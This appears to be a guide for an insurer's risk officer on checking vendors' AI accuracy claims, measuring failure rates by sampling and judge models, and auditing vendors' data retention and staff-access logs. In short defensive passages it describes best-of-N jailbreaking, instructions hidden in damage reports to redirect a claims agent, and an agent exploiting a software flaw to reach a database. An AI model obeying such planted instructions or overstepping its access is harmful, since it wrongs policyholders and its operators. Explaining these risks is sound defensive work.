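When vendors publish accuracy figures, outsiders have sometimes checked them. One of the best-known checks concerns a statistical prediction model, not a language model. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, supplied hospitals with a tool that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the tool's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical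 centre.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the tool gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the tool raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

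Epic replied that the researchers had not done the analysis and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the tool. Tuning the alert threshold would have changed the number of alarms and missed cases, but not the area under the curve, which does not depend on the threshold. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore needs another explanation, such as different patients or a different definition of sepsis. A hospital that bought the tool based on Epic's figures had no way to know which explanation applied to its own wards.

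### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Legal research companies made bolder claims for their AI tools in 2023. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters on avoiding them and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer based on them. The claims agent looks up policies in much the same way. According to *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, the companies had given no hard evidence for their claims and had not precisely defined a hallucination.

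*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, tested the tools on more than 200 legal questions and counted two kinds of error. An answer could be wrong about the law or the facts, or it could describe the law correctly but cite a source that does not support it (infoDOCKET, 2024). The second kind is easy to miss because the reader has to open the source to notice it.

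Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so more than 34% of the time, according to Stanford HAI. All of them made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Retrieval therefore reduced errors but did not eliminate them, although the tools had been advertised as if it would. These figures are from 2024, and the tools and the models behind them have changed since.

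The first version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) did not include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down the researchers' requests for access. After they published results for Ask Practical Law AI, the company objected that they had tested the wrong product and gave them access to Westlaw's tool. The version dated 30 May added Westlaw's results. A vendor can thus delay an unfavourable result by refusing access, although in this case publicity seems to have led Thomson Reuters to grant it.

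Thomson Reuters responded that it had tested the Westlaw tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading the answers, and found about 90% accurate. It suggested that the Stanford team had used types of question that its customers rarely or never ask. The Stanford set did deliberately include hard cases, such as questions with a false premise. Both figures could therefore be correct for their own questions, and a law firm would have to decide which set was more like its work. The Stanford researchers promised to release their data, the tools' answers and their grading, which would let a firm compare its own work with the questions that produced the higher error rate.

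### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised error rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000, which is the same limit, for "severe" ones.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that at least four large Texas hospitals used the product and that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, fewer than about 54 would have contained a severe hallucination. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. A buyer could reasonably have asked Pieces how many it had checked.

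In September 2024 the Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, says the settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* adds that the definitions must appear clearly in the company's advertising.

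Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The settlement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. The settlement did not establish the true rate, so the case doesn't prove that the product was inaccurate. The main dispute was over the word "severe". If the vendor decides which errors are severe, it can report a tiny rate for a product that makes many mistakes.

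### Results from vendors that agreed to take part

By 2025 some vendors were letting outsiders compare their products. That February, the testing company Vals AI published a report on legal AI tools. An assistant from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, scored 94.8% on questions about documents. The best score for summarising documents was 77.2%, from Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. An average across all tasks would hide this difference, which would matter to an insurer whose claims handlers rely on summaries.

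Vendors chose which tasks their products would be tested on, and LexisNexis withdrew from the comparison. The published scores therefore come from companies that expected to do reasonably well. A vendor that didn't take part may have had a good reason, but a buyer should ask for its results on the same tasks.

### The same model in an app and through an API

A dispute in autumn 2026 was about which version of a product the testers had used. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, covered a test of seven chatbots before the midterm elections. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The seven included Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, whose makers also sell AI to businesses.

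Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that in October's data, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The overall rate would therefore have been a poor guide for a company choosing between them.

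Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on Claude's website. If so, the missing safeguards don't explain most of the errors.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. When someone types a question into an app, the vendor may add instructions, search the web for current information and filter the answer. When a customer's software sends the question through the API, the customer has to decide which of those extras to add. A model without a search tool has to answer a question about a registration deadline from its training data, which may predate a change in the rules.

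But this reply should worry business customers more than reassure them. The insurer's claims agent uses an API, so if safeguards are inactive in the API, the agent runs without them. An error rate measured in the app would probably understate the agent's errors. A rate measured through the API would not apply to the staff's workspace assistant, which runs the model inside the vendor's own harness. The insurer therefore needs separate error rates for the two systems, even if both use the same model.

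Error rates also depend on which questions are asked and what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That is more than double October's 13.9%, but it counts incomplete answers as failures. A third test, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, used 400 prompts for each model and covered ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. Choosing such states helps the test find errors, but it probably also makes the error rate higher than voters would see across the whole country.

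Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections. This may well be true, in which case October's figure for Copilot was out of date within weeks. Vendors can fix the particular failures a published test exposes, so a better score on the same questions may not mean better answers to other questions.

Epic, Thomson Reuters and Anthropic each replied that the outsiders had used the wrong settings, questions or interface. They were right that accuracy depends on the customer's task and set-up, but this also applies to their own marketing figures, which come from settings and questions that the vendor chose. When a vendor quotes the insurer an accuracy rate, the insurer should ask what counted as an error, who picked the cases and graded them, and which version, instructions and interface the vendor used. If the vendor can't answer, the figure may help the insurer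 choose which products to try, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how many policyholders will be wrongly refused.

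## How can a company measure failure rates in its own use?

The insurer can measure for itself how often its claims agent refuses valid claims, because it has real claims and staff who know how to decide them. It defines what counts as a failure, draws a random sample of past claims from its traces, has experts decide those claims, and compares their decisions with the agent's. It then repeats the measurement on a schedule and after every change to the model, the instructions or the policy database.

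### Deciding what counts as a failure

The agent can refuse a claim that the policy covers, pay one that the policy excludes, or decide one that it should have passed to a person. These errors harm different people, so the insurer should count them separately. It should also define each error in writing before anyone sees results, because otherwise the people who built the agent will be tempted to excuse borderline cases.

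At least two experienced handlers should decide each sampled claim without seeing the agent's decision, since people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen. If the handlers disagree on 5% of claims, the insurer can't reliably measure a 2% failure rate until it has settled how to decide the disputed claims.

Summaries from the workspace assistant are harder to score because a good summary can take many forms. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a method that would also work for these summaries. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI tool that drafted 7,545 notes of patients' visits, and they assessed 356 of the drafts. They looked for details wrongly included, details left out, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The insurer's reviewers could use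 the same scale, with a missing exclusion clause near the top and a misspelt street name near the bottom.

Reviewers should also note where each failure arose. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models. Some teams had plenty of evaluation data but couldn't use it to improve the product because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model.

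### What a random sample can tell the officer

Suppose the agent handled 10,000 claims last quarter, paying 8,000, refusing 1,000 and sending 1,000 to a person. A sample of 300 from all the claims would contain only about 30 refusals, so the insurer samples 300 refusals and 300 payments instead. Software should pick the claims at random, because a manager would tend to choose the unusual ones they remember.

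The experts find that 24 of the 300 refusals (8%) and 3 of the 300 payments (1%) were wrong. At those rates across all claims, about 80 policyholders were wrongly refused and about 80 received money the policy did not cover.

"The failure rate" can now mean two things. The agent refused 80 valid claims, which made up 8% of all its refusals. But it handled about 8,000 valid claims in total, so it refused only 1% of them. Both figures are correct, and a vendor or project manager who wanted to look good would quote the 1%.

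The result also depends on which refusals happened to be sampled. With 24 errors in 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 12%, so the true number of wrongful refusals among the 1,000 is probably between 50 and 120. That range is precise enough to show that the storm-damage claim was not an isolated error. To find all the other policyholders who were wrongly refused, the insurer would have to review all 1,000 refusals.

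### Complaints and feedback buttons

If the insurer counted complaints instead of doing this work, it would underestimate the agent's error rate. Suppose 80 of 1,000 refusals were wrong and one in ten of the affected policyholders complained. The insurer would receive eight justified complaints and might conclude that the agent gets 0.8% of refusals wrong, when the true figure is 8%. It would also miss wrongful payments entirely, because nobody complains about receiving one.

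Ratings from an assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can mislead in the other direction. If 4% of 10,000 summaries are faulty, and handlers click thumbs-down on a fifth of the faulty ones and thumbs-up on 2% of the good ones, the insurer collects 80 negative and 192 positive ratings. Averaging these ratings gives a failure rate of 29%, about seven times the true rate.

Ratings from real users are sparse. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined the logs of 372 software developers at Google and found that they had rated about 0.6% of the turns in their conversations with a coding assistant. In a hospital pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%) and gave no feedback on any use of the tool to draft notes.

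*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployment where user ratings implied that 34% of answers were satisfactory, while the estimated true figure was 83%. The paper proposes a statistical correction that groups conversations by topic and adjusts for how often users rate each group. In simulations, the corrected estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. However, the correction needed rough advance knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Without it, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. Even a 4-point error would make the estimate useless for measuring a failure rate of about 4%.

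Users also rate only what they notice, and Nam and colleagues point out that someone can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong. The handler who signed the storm-damage refusal might well have given the faulty summary a thumbs-up. Feedback is still an easy way to find problems, particularly if the form asks what went wrong. A specialist in legal products told van der Maden and colleagues that a yes-or-no answer could not show which kind of failure had occurred.

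### How many cases are enough?

If the experts check 300 payments and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct payments in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

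Detecting a change takes more cases than most people expect. Let *p*₁ be the rate in one period and *p*₂ the rate in the next. The number of cases to check in each period is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is based on the conventional choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's "power"). For a rise in failures from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

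| Change to detect | Cases in each period |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 70% to 60% | 350 |
| Failures rise from 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| Success falls from 70% to 67% | 3,760 |
| Failures rise from 2% to 3% | 3,820 |

An insurer that checked 300 cases a quarter would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time. A three-point fall in success is even harder to detect, because the number of cases needed depends on the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. Modest declines therefore escape notice, even at vendors with far more data than their customers. This is also a reason to be careful when choosing between products. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

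*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating a test's statistical power before running it. An insurer may then find that it can't afford a test that would detect a one-point rise and decide to look only for larger ones, which is reasonable if done openly.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which insurance claims often are not. A single storm can produce hundreds of claims under the same policy wording, and if the agent misreads that wording, it will get them all wrong. Three hundred claims from one storm may contain little more information than a handful from different events. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by treating all rewordings of one question as a single unit. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.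 The insurer should group its claims by event and policy type before it calculates a margin of error.

### Running the same cases again

The insurer needs far fewer cases to compare the old and new versions of the agent if it runs the same claims through both. If it uses separate samples, one quarter's claims may be harder than the other's, which adds noise to the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing systems question by question to remove this source of noise.

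Only the cases whose result changes matter in this comparison. Suppose success falls from 70% to 67% because 5% of cases go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. In total 7% of the results change, and the number of cases needed is about

7.85 × 0.07 / 0.03² = 610

The insurer would see roughly 30 claims get worse and 12 get better. It can use McNemar's test, a standard method, to check whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. This requires 610 cases instead of two samples of 3,760, and the experts have to decide each case only once. Because the agent always gives one of three answers, software can compare each new run with the stored answers.

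The saving shrinks if the agent's results vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. If 13% of cases got worse and 10% got better, detecting the same three-point fall would take about 2,000 cases. The insurer can measure this variation by running the unchanged agent twice on the same cases.

Each rerun must use the policies and reports as they stood when the claim arrived, so the insurer has to save copies at that time. It should also hide part of the set from its engineers, who may otherwise adjust the instructions until the agent does well on those claims. A fixed set can't show that incoming claims have changed, for example because the insurer has started to cover boats, so it still needs a fresh random sample each quarter.

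The insurer should rerun the cases whenever it changes its own instructions or sees any sign that the model has changed. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* tested GPT-5.1 Thinking on applying the official definitions of hospital infections to 70 written cases. The same model was 78.6% accurate with one prompt and 95.7% accurate with another that held it more closely to the rules.

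### A second model as judge

Experts are expensive, so many companies use another language model to grade the answers. This judge model receives the claim file and the assistant's summary and marks the summary as acceptable or faulty. It sometimes passes faulty summaries and sometimes flags good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good summaries that it passes.

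If the insurer knows both, it can correct the judge's count:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of summaries, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, half the uncorrected figure. Among 1,000 summaries, 40 would be faulty, and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 good ones (5%), so most of its flags would be false.

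Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction, which dates from 1978, to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also give a formula for the margin of error, which has to allow for uncertainty about both the judge and the sample. The margin can be wide. Suppose the judge grades 5,000 summaries and the insurer estimates the judge's accuracy from 200 good and 50 faulty summaries that experts have labelled. The 95% interval around the 4% then runs from zero to about 8%. With 1,000 good and 50 faulty summaries, it narrows to between 2% and 6%.

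But if the experts had counted the faults in 1,050 random summaries without a judge, their interval would have been about 3% to 5%. So for rare failures, a judge saves work only if the insurer can measure its accuracy once and rely on that measurement for many months.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why that is risky. The judges graded two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. Fiedler scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.64 and 0.67 on the two models' mathematics answers. In biology, it scored 0.53 on one model's answers but only 0.18, close to guessing, on the other's. When Fiedler reused one model's correction for the other, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better.

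This matters most after a vendor's update. Suppose the assistant's new model writes in a different style, and the judge now wrongly flags 8% of good summaries instead of 5%. The true failure rate is still 4%, but the old correction gives 7.8%, so the insurer would think the update had nearly doubled the assistant's errors. The insurer needs experts to label a new set of summaries whenever the assistant's model or the judge changes.

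Other recent work has found more specific biases. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model rated model-written feedback higher than human raters did, and human-written feedback lower. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that models revised with and without a user's feedback. When a model could fix a problem only with the feedback, the judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one. A judge that lacks the knowledge to spot an error will also fail to reward an answer that corrects it. For example, if the assistant and the judge both wrongly treat storm damage as excluded from a policy, the judge will pass every summary that contains this error.

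A judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. If it graded 10,000 summaries, of which 400 were faulty, it would flag 800. Experts who read those 800 would find 320 real faults, compared with about 32 in 800 summaries chosen at random. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that work in roughly this way. The judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts read the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. The insurer needs that random sample too, because only the sample could reveal any of the 80 faults the judge missed.

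### How many organisations test at all?

The best figures on customers' own testing come from US hospitals' use of predictive models, such as Epic's sepsis tool. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a *Health Affairs* study based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that had bought theirs, although buyers know less about their models and have more reason to test them.

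Those percentages probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government analysis of the same survey, reports that 63% of hospitals had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2023, and a further 17% had checked some or a few. By 2024, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and the survey did not establish how good the checks were.

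Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were less likely to run local tests on models used for billing or outpatient follow-up than on models used to predict inpatients' risks. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as low-risk. An insurer could make the same mistake with a tool that only sorts claims.

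Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The testing figures above don't cover these tools, whose output is much harder to score than a risk estimate.

Surveys of agents built on language models are smaller. Pan and colleagues studied 20 teams in depth and found that 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers. In their separate survey of people working on 86 deployed agents, only 31 answered the question about evaluation. Of those, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used models to judge them. Human checking can stop a bad answer from reaching a customer, but a company can calculate a failure rate from it only if someone records what the checkers changed. One team, whose agent helps doctors get insurers'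 approval for treatment, learned of errors only through delayed approvals and financial losses.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025. About 89% had some form of monitoring for their agents, but only 52.4% ran tests on prepared cases and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for this work and most of its respondents were in the technology industry, so the share that tests is probably lower among ordinary companies. Many firms evidently have records they could sample but have never sampled them.

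Companies that test their agents may still miss failures. Machine Learning Times' *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports on a survey of 157 enterprises, half of which had released an agent that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. This doesn't prove that the evaluations were bad, because an agent that fails on 1% of cases can pass a sensible test and still fail some customers.

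### Failures that a sample won't contain

Some failures are too rare to be found reliably in any affordable sample. If the agent makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 claims, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the insurer would need to check about 30,000 claims. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of studies of generative AI in hospital administration, found that good average quality could coexist with errors that had serious consequences. The insurer could reduce the danger by sending every claim above a certain value to a person, whatever the measured failure rate.

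A sample of last quarter's claims also reflects only last quarter's conditions. It has no claims from a kind of disaster that has not yet happened, and probably none in which a fraudster hid instructions to the agent in a damage report. If a vendor's servers malfunction for one afternoon, a quarterly sample may include only two or three claims from that day.

For these situations, the insurer has to write its own test cases, such as a damage report with a hidden instruction or a policy with two contradictory clauses. It should leave the results out of the failure rate, since these cases are harder than ordinary claims. Its staff can only write tests for dangers they have thought of. A developer that has tested the same model against thousands of attacks may know of others that the insurer can't discover from its own claims.

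## Can a company inspect the vendor itself?

The risk officer also has to find out which companies received the policyholder's details, how long those companies keep them and who can read them. The insurer can't learn this from its own logs, which don't record what happens on the vendor's side. It has to rely on the vendor's published rules, the vendor's records of what its staff do, reports from outside auditors, or a contractual right to inspect.

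### What happens to a prompt after the model answers

Vendors use software to screen prompts and answers for misuse because there is too much text for people to read. A person may then look at some of what the software flags. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

The main protection against people reading a customer's text is for the vendor not to keep it. Under what Anthropic's *API and data retention* now calls Legacy ZDR (zero data retention), Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after it has returned the answer. OpenAI offers zero data retention on its API to "qualifying organizations", according to an April 2026 version of OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Customers of both companies need the vendor's approval to use ZDR.

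Zero data retention also has exceptions. If Anthropic's safety software flags a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it may keep data for longer than usual where the law requires it. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are not the text itself. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

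An engineer can also accidentally use a feature that ZDR does not cover. Anthropic's ZDR excludes its Files API, which stores uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and its batch service, which keeps data for 29 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. If the insurer's engineers uploaded damage reports through the Files API, the requests would succeed and Anthropic would store the reports, even though the insurer had a ZDR contract.

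The staff assistant can't have ZDR, because Anthropic does not offer it for chats in Claude Enterprise. Claude Code is an exception, but Anthropic has to enable ZDR for it separately.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary ZDR on its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Companies with ZDR had to accept this storage or use other models, while nothing changed for companies that already allowed retention.

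The current version of that page, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Software that checks each request and then discards it may never detect the pattern. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

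A company with ZDR can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace and leave the others unchanged. The insurer could therefore test Claude Fable 5.2 on invented claims in one workspace and keep real policyholders' data in another.

Many regulated companies still found the rule unacceptable. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep ZDR available. Axios contrasted the two companies' policies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By 2 September, Anthropic had announced a replacement for the rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and was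 giving eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the replacement was ready.

The replacement keeps the 30-day idea but moves the data. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, it entered public beta in November and works as follows:

1. Prompts and answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys.
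2. Automated systems search the stored conversations for patterns across requests.
3. If they find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates.

Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. The customer controls the storage account's audit log, so it can get its own evidence of when the vendor's systems read the data, which is better than a promise about what happens on someone else's servers.

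OpenAI's planned system, Private Safety Processing, is similar, but OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of each alert and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation. OpenAI was testing the system in August and planned to begin a wider release in September.

Safety Cases could also warn a company about its own agents, for instance if one exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. They would not have helped with the wrongly refused insurance claim for storm damage. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.

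The arrangement also has drawbacks. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The batch service does not accept new jobs, and a customer that uses its own encryption key loses structured outputs on the affected models. Structured outputs force an answer into a fixed format, which engineers would want for the claims agent.

### When a person at Anthropic reads a prompt

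A company that lets Anthropic keep its data can ask for a record of who looks at it. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, as of late 2026, describes a tool that adds an event to an eligible customer's Activity Feed whenever an Anthropic employee manually views a covered prompt or answer. Anthropic creates these events through the internal tools its staff use to access the content.

In the documentation's example, someone in the Safeguards department viewed a message for a safety review, and Anthropic recorded the event about three seconds later. The record identifies the message, the customer's organisation and the workspace, but not the employee, because the email address field is always empty.

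Anthropic uses four reason codes, two for viewing content and two for preserving it beyond the normal period:

| Code | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `safety_review` | A person viewed the content | A safety or usage-policy investigation |
| `incident_response` | A person viewed the content | An incident affecting the customer |
| `policy_violation_investigation` | Anthropic preserved the content | An investigation of a policy violation |
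| `csae_report` | Anthropic preserved the content | Evidence for a child safety report |

Preservation matters most to customers that encrypt their data with their own key. Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved copy without using that key, so the customer can't cut off access to it by withdrawing the key. Automated systems can also start a preservation, but automated processing otherwise creates no event, however many classifiers have read the text.

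To use the record, the insurer needs good logs of its own. The event contains the message identifier that the API returned with the original answer. If the engineers saved that identifier in the claims agent's trace, the officer can see that a reviewer read the storm-damage claim. Otherwise, the officer can tell that someone at Anthropic read something, but not what it was.

Events can take up to two business days to appear. A program that requests the past hour's events every hour would miss the late ones, so Anthropic tells customers to overlap their searches by at least two business days. As with the Activity Feed, coverage is reliable only once the tool is on.

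The larger gap is that the tool does not cover Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, the Google-managed version of Claude, or seats in Claude Enterprise. It covers Anthropic's own API, Claude Code used with an API key, and Claude Platform on AWS. If a reviewer opened the chat in which the claims handler asked for a summary, the insurer's feed would not show it. Anthropic says an empty feed means no person there has viewed the customer's content, but for this insurer that assurance could apply only to the claims agent.

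### How the signed log works

A vendor could delete an embarrassing event from an ordinary feed. To guard against this, Anthropic offers a transparency log in beta, an append-only, signed record of the same events. Customers can check it on their own machines.

Logs of this kind normally use a structure called a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. If anyone changes even one character of the data, the code changes, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same code. Suppose a log holds four events, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each event, then combines the hashes in pairs:

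*h*(AB) = hash of *h*(A) and *h*(B)

*h*(CD) = hash of *h*(C) and *h*(D)

root = hash of *h*(AB) and *h*(CD)

The operator signs the root, which now depends on every event in the log.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular event is in the log. To prove that event C is in the log, the operator supplies *h*(D) and *h*(AB). The insurer calculates *h*(C) from its own copy of the event, combines it with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), and combines that with *h*(AB) to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the log contains exactly the event the insurer received. Even for a log of a million events, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

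A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose two more events, E and F, arrive. The new root is the hash of the old root and *h*(EF). The operator supplies *h*(EF), and the insurer hashes it with the old root it saved earlier and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had removed B, the first four events would no longer produce the saved root, and no value for *h*(EF) would make the results match. The insurer therefore has to save each signed root. Microsoft uses the same structure to record signed software, with receipts that prove where an entry is in the log and that nobody has changed it since.

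Anthropic also numbers the events in each customer's log, starting from zero. If the insurer has events 40 and 42 but still lacks 41 after several days, it should ask Anthropic why. Before asking, it must collect both views and preservations, because the log includes both and a search for only one kind would leave gaps even when no events are missing.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on whether the operator runs the log correctly from checks on whether the entries themselves are trustworthy. It warns that people often complete some of the checks and assume they have done them all.

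Even a customer that does every check can't prove that the log records every view. If an Anthropic employee read a prompt through a tool that the company had forgotten to connect to the log, there would be no event, no hash and no gap in the numbering, so every proof would still succeed. The Copilot flaw of 2025 caused similar omissions in Microsoft's audit log.

A company with its own encryption key has one partial cross-check, because its cloud provider logs each use of the key. But Anthropic keeps keys in memory for short periods, so a person can read a message without adding an entry to that log. Testing whether the record is complete would require examining Anthropic's internal tools.

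### Staff access at Google and Microsoft

Google also has a tool called Access Transparency for its cloud services. According to Google's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, an entry shows what Google's staff accessed, what they did, when and why, and may include a support case number and the employee's location. Anthropic doesn't give the employee's location, which could matter to an insurer that has promised to keep data within one region.

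Google's version for office software also covers a type of product that Anthropic's leaves out. *Access Transparency* lists Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Drive and Docs among the services that create log entries. If the insurer kept its claim files in Drive, it could learn that a Google employee had opened one. It would need to check separately whether the log covers prompts to an AI assistant, because a file and a conversation about it may be stored in different places.

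With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft's closest equivalent, a support engineer who needs to open a customer's content to fix a problem must first get approval from the customer's administrator. This gives the customer more control than a notice two days later, but it is designed mainly for support work, and Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies and legal demands. An insurer that relies on it should ask Microsoft whether it also applies to staff who review prompts for misuse.

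### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

When a customer asks to inspect a vendor, the vendor usually offers an auditor's report instead. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the procedures and technical measures ("controls") that the vendor uses to manage risks. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity".

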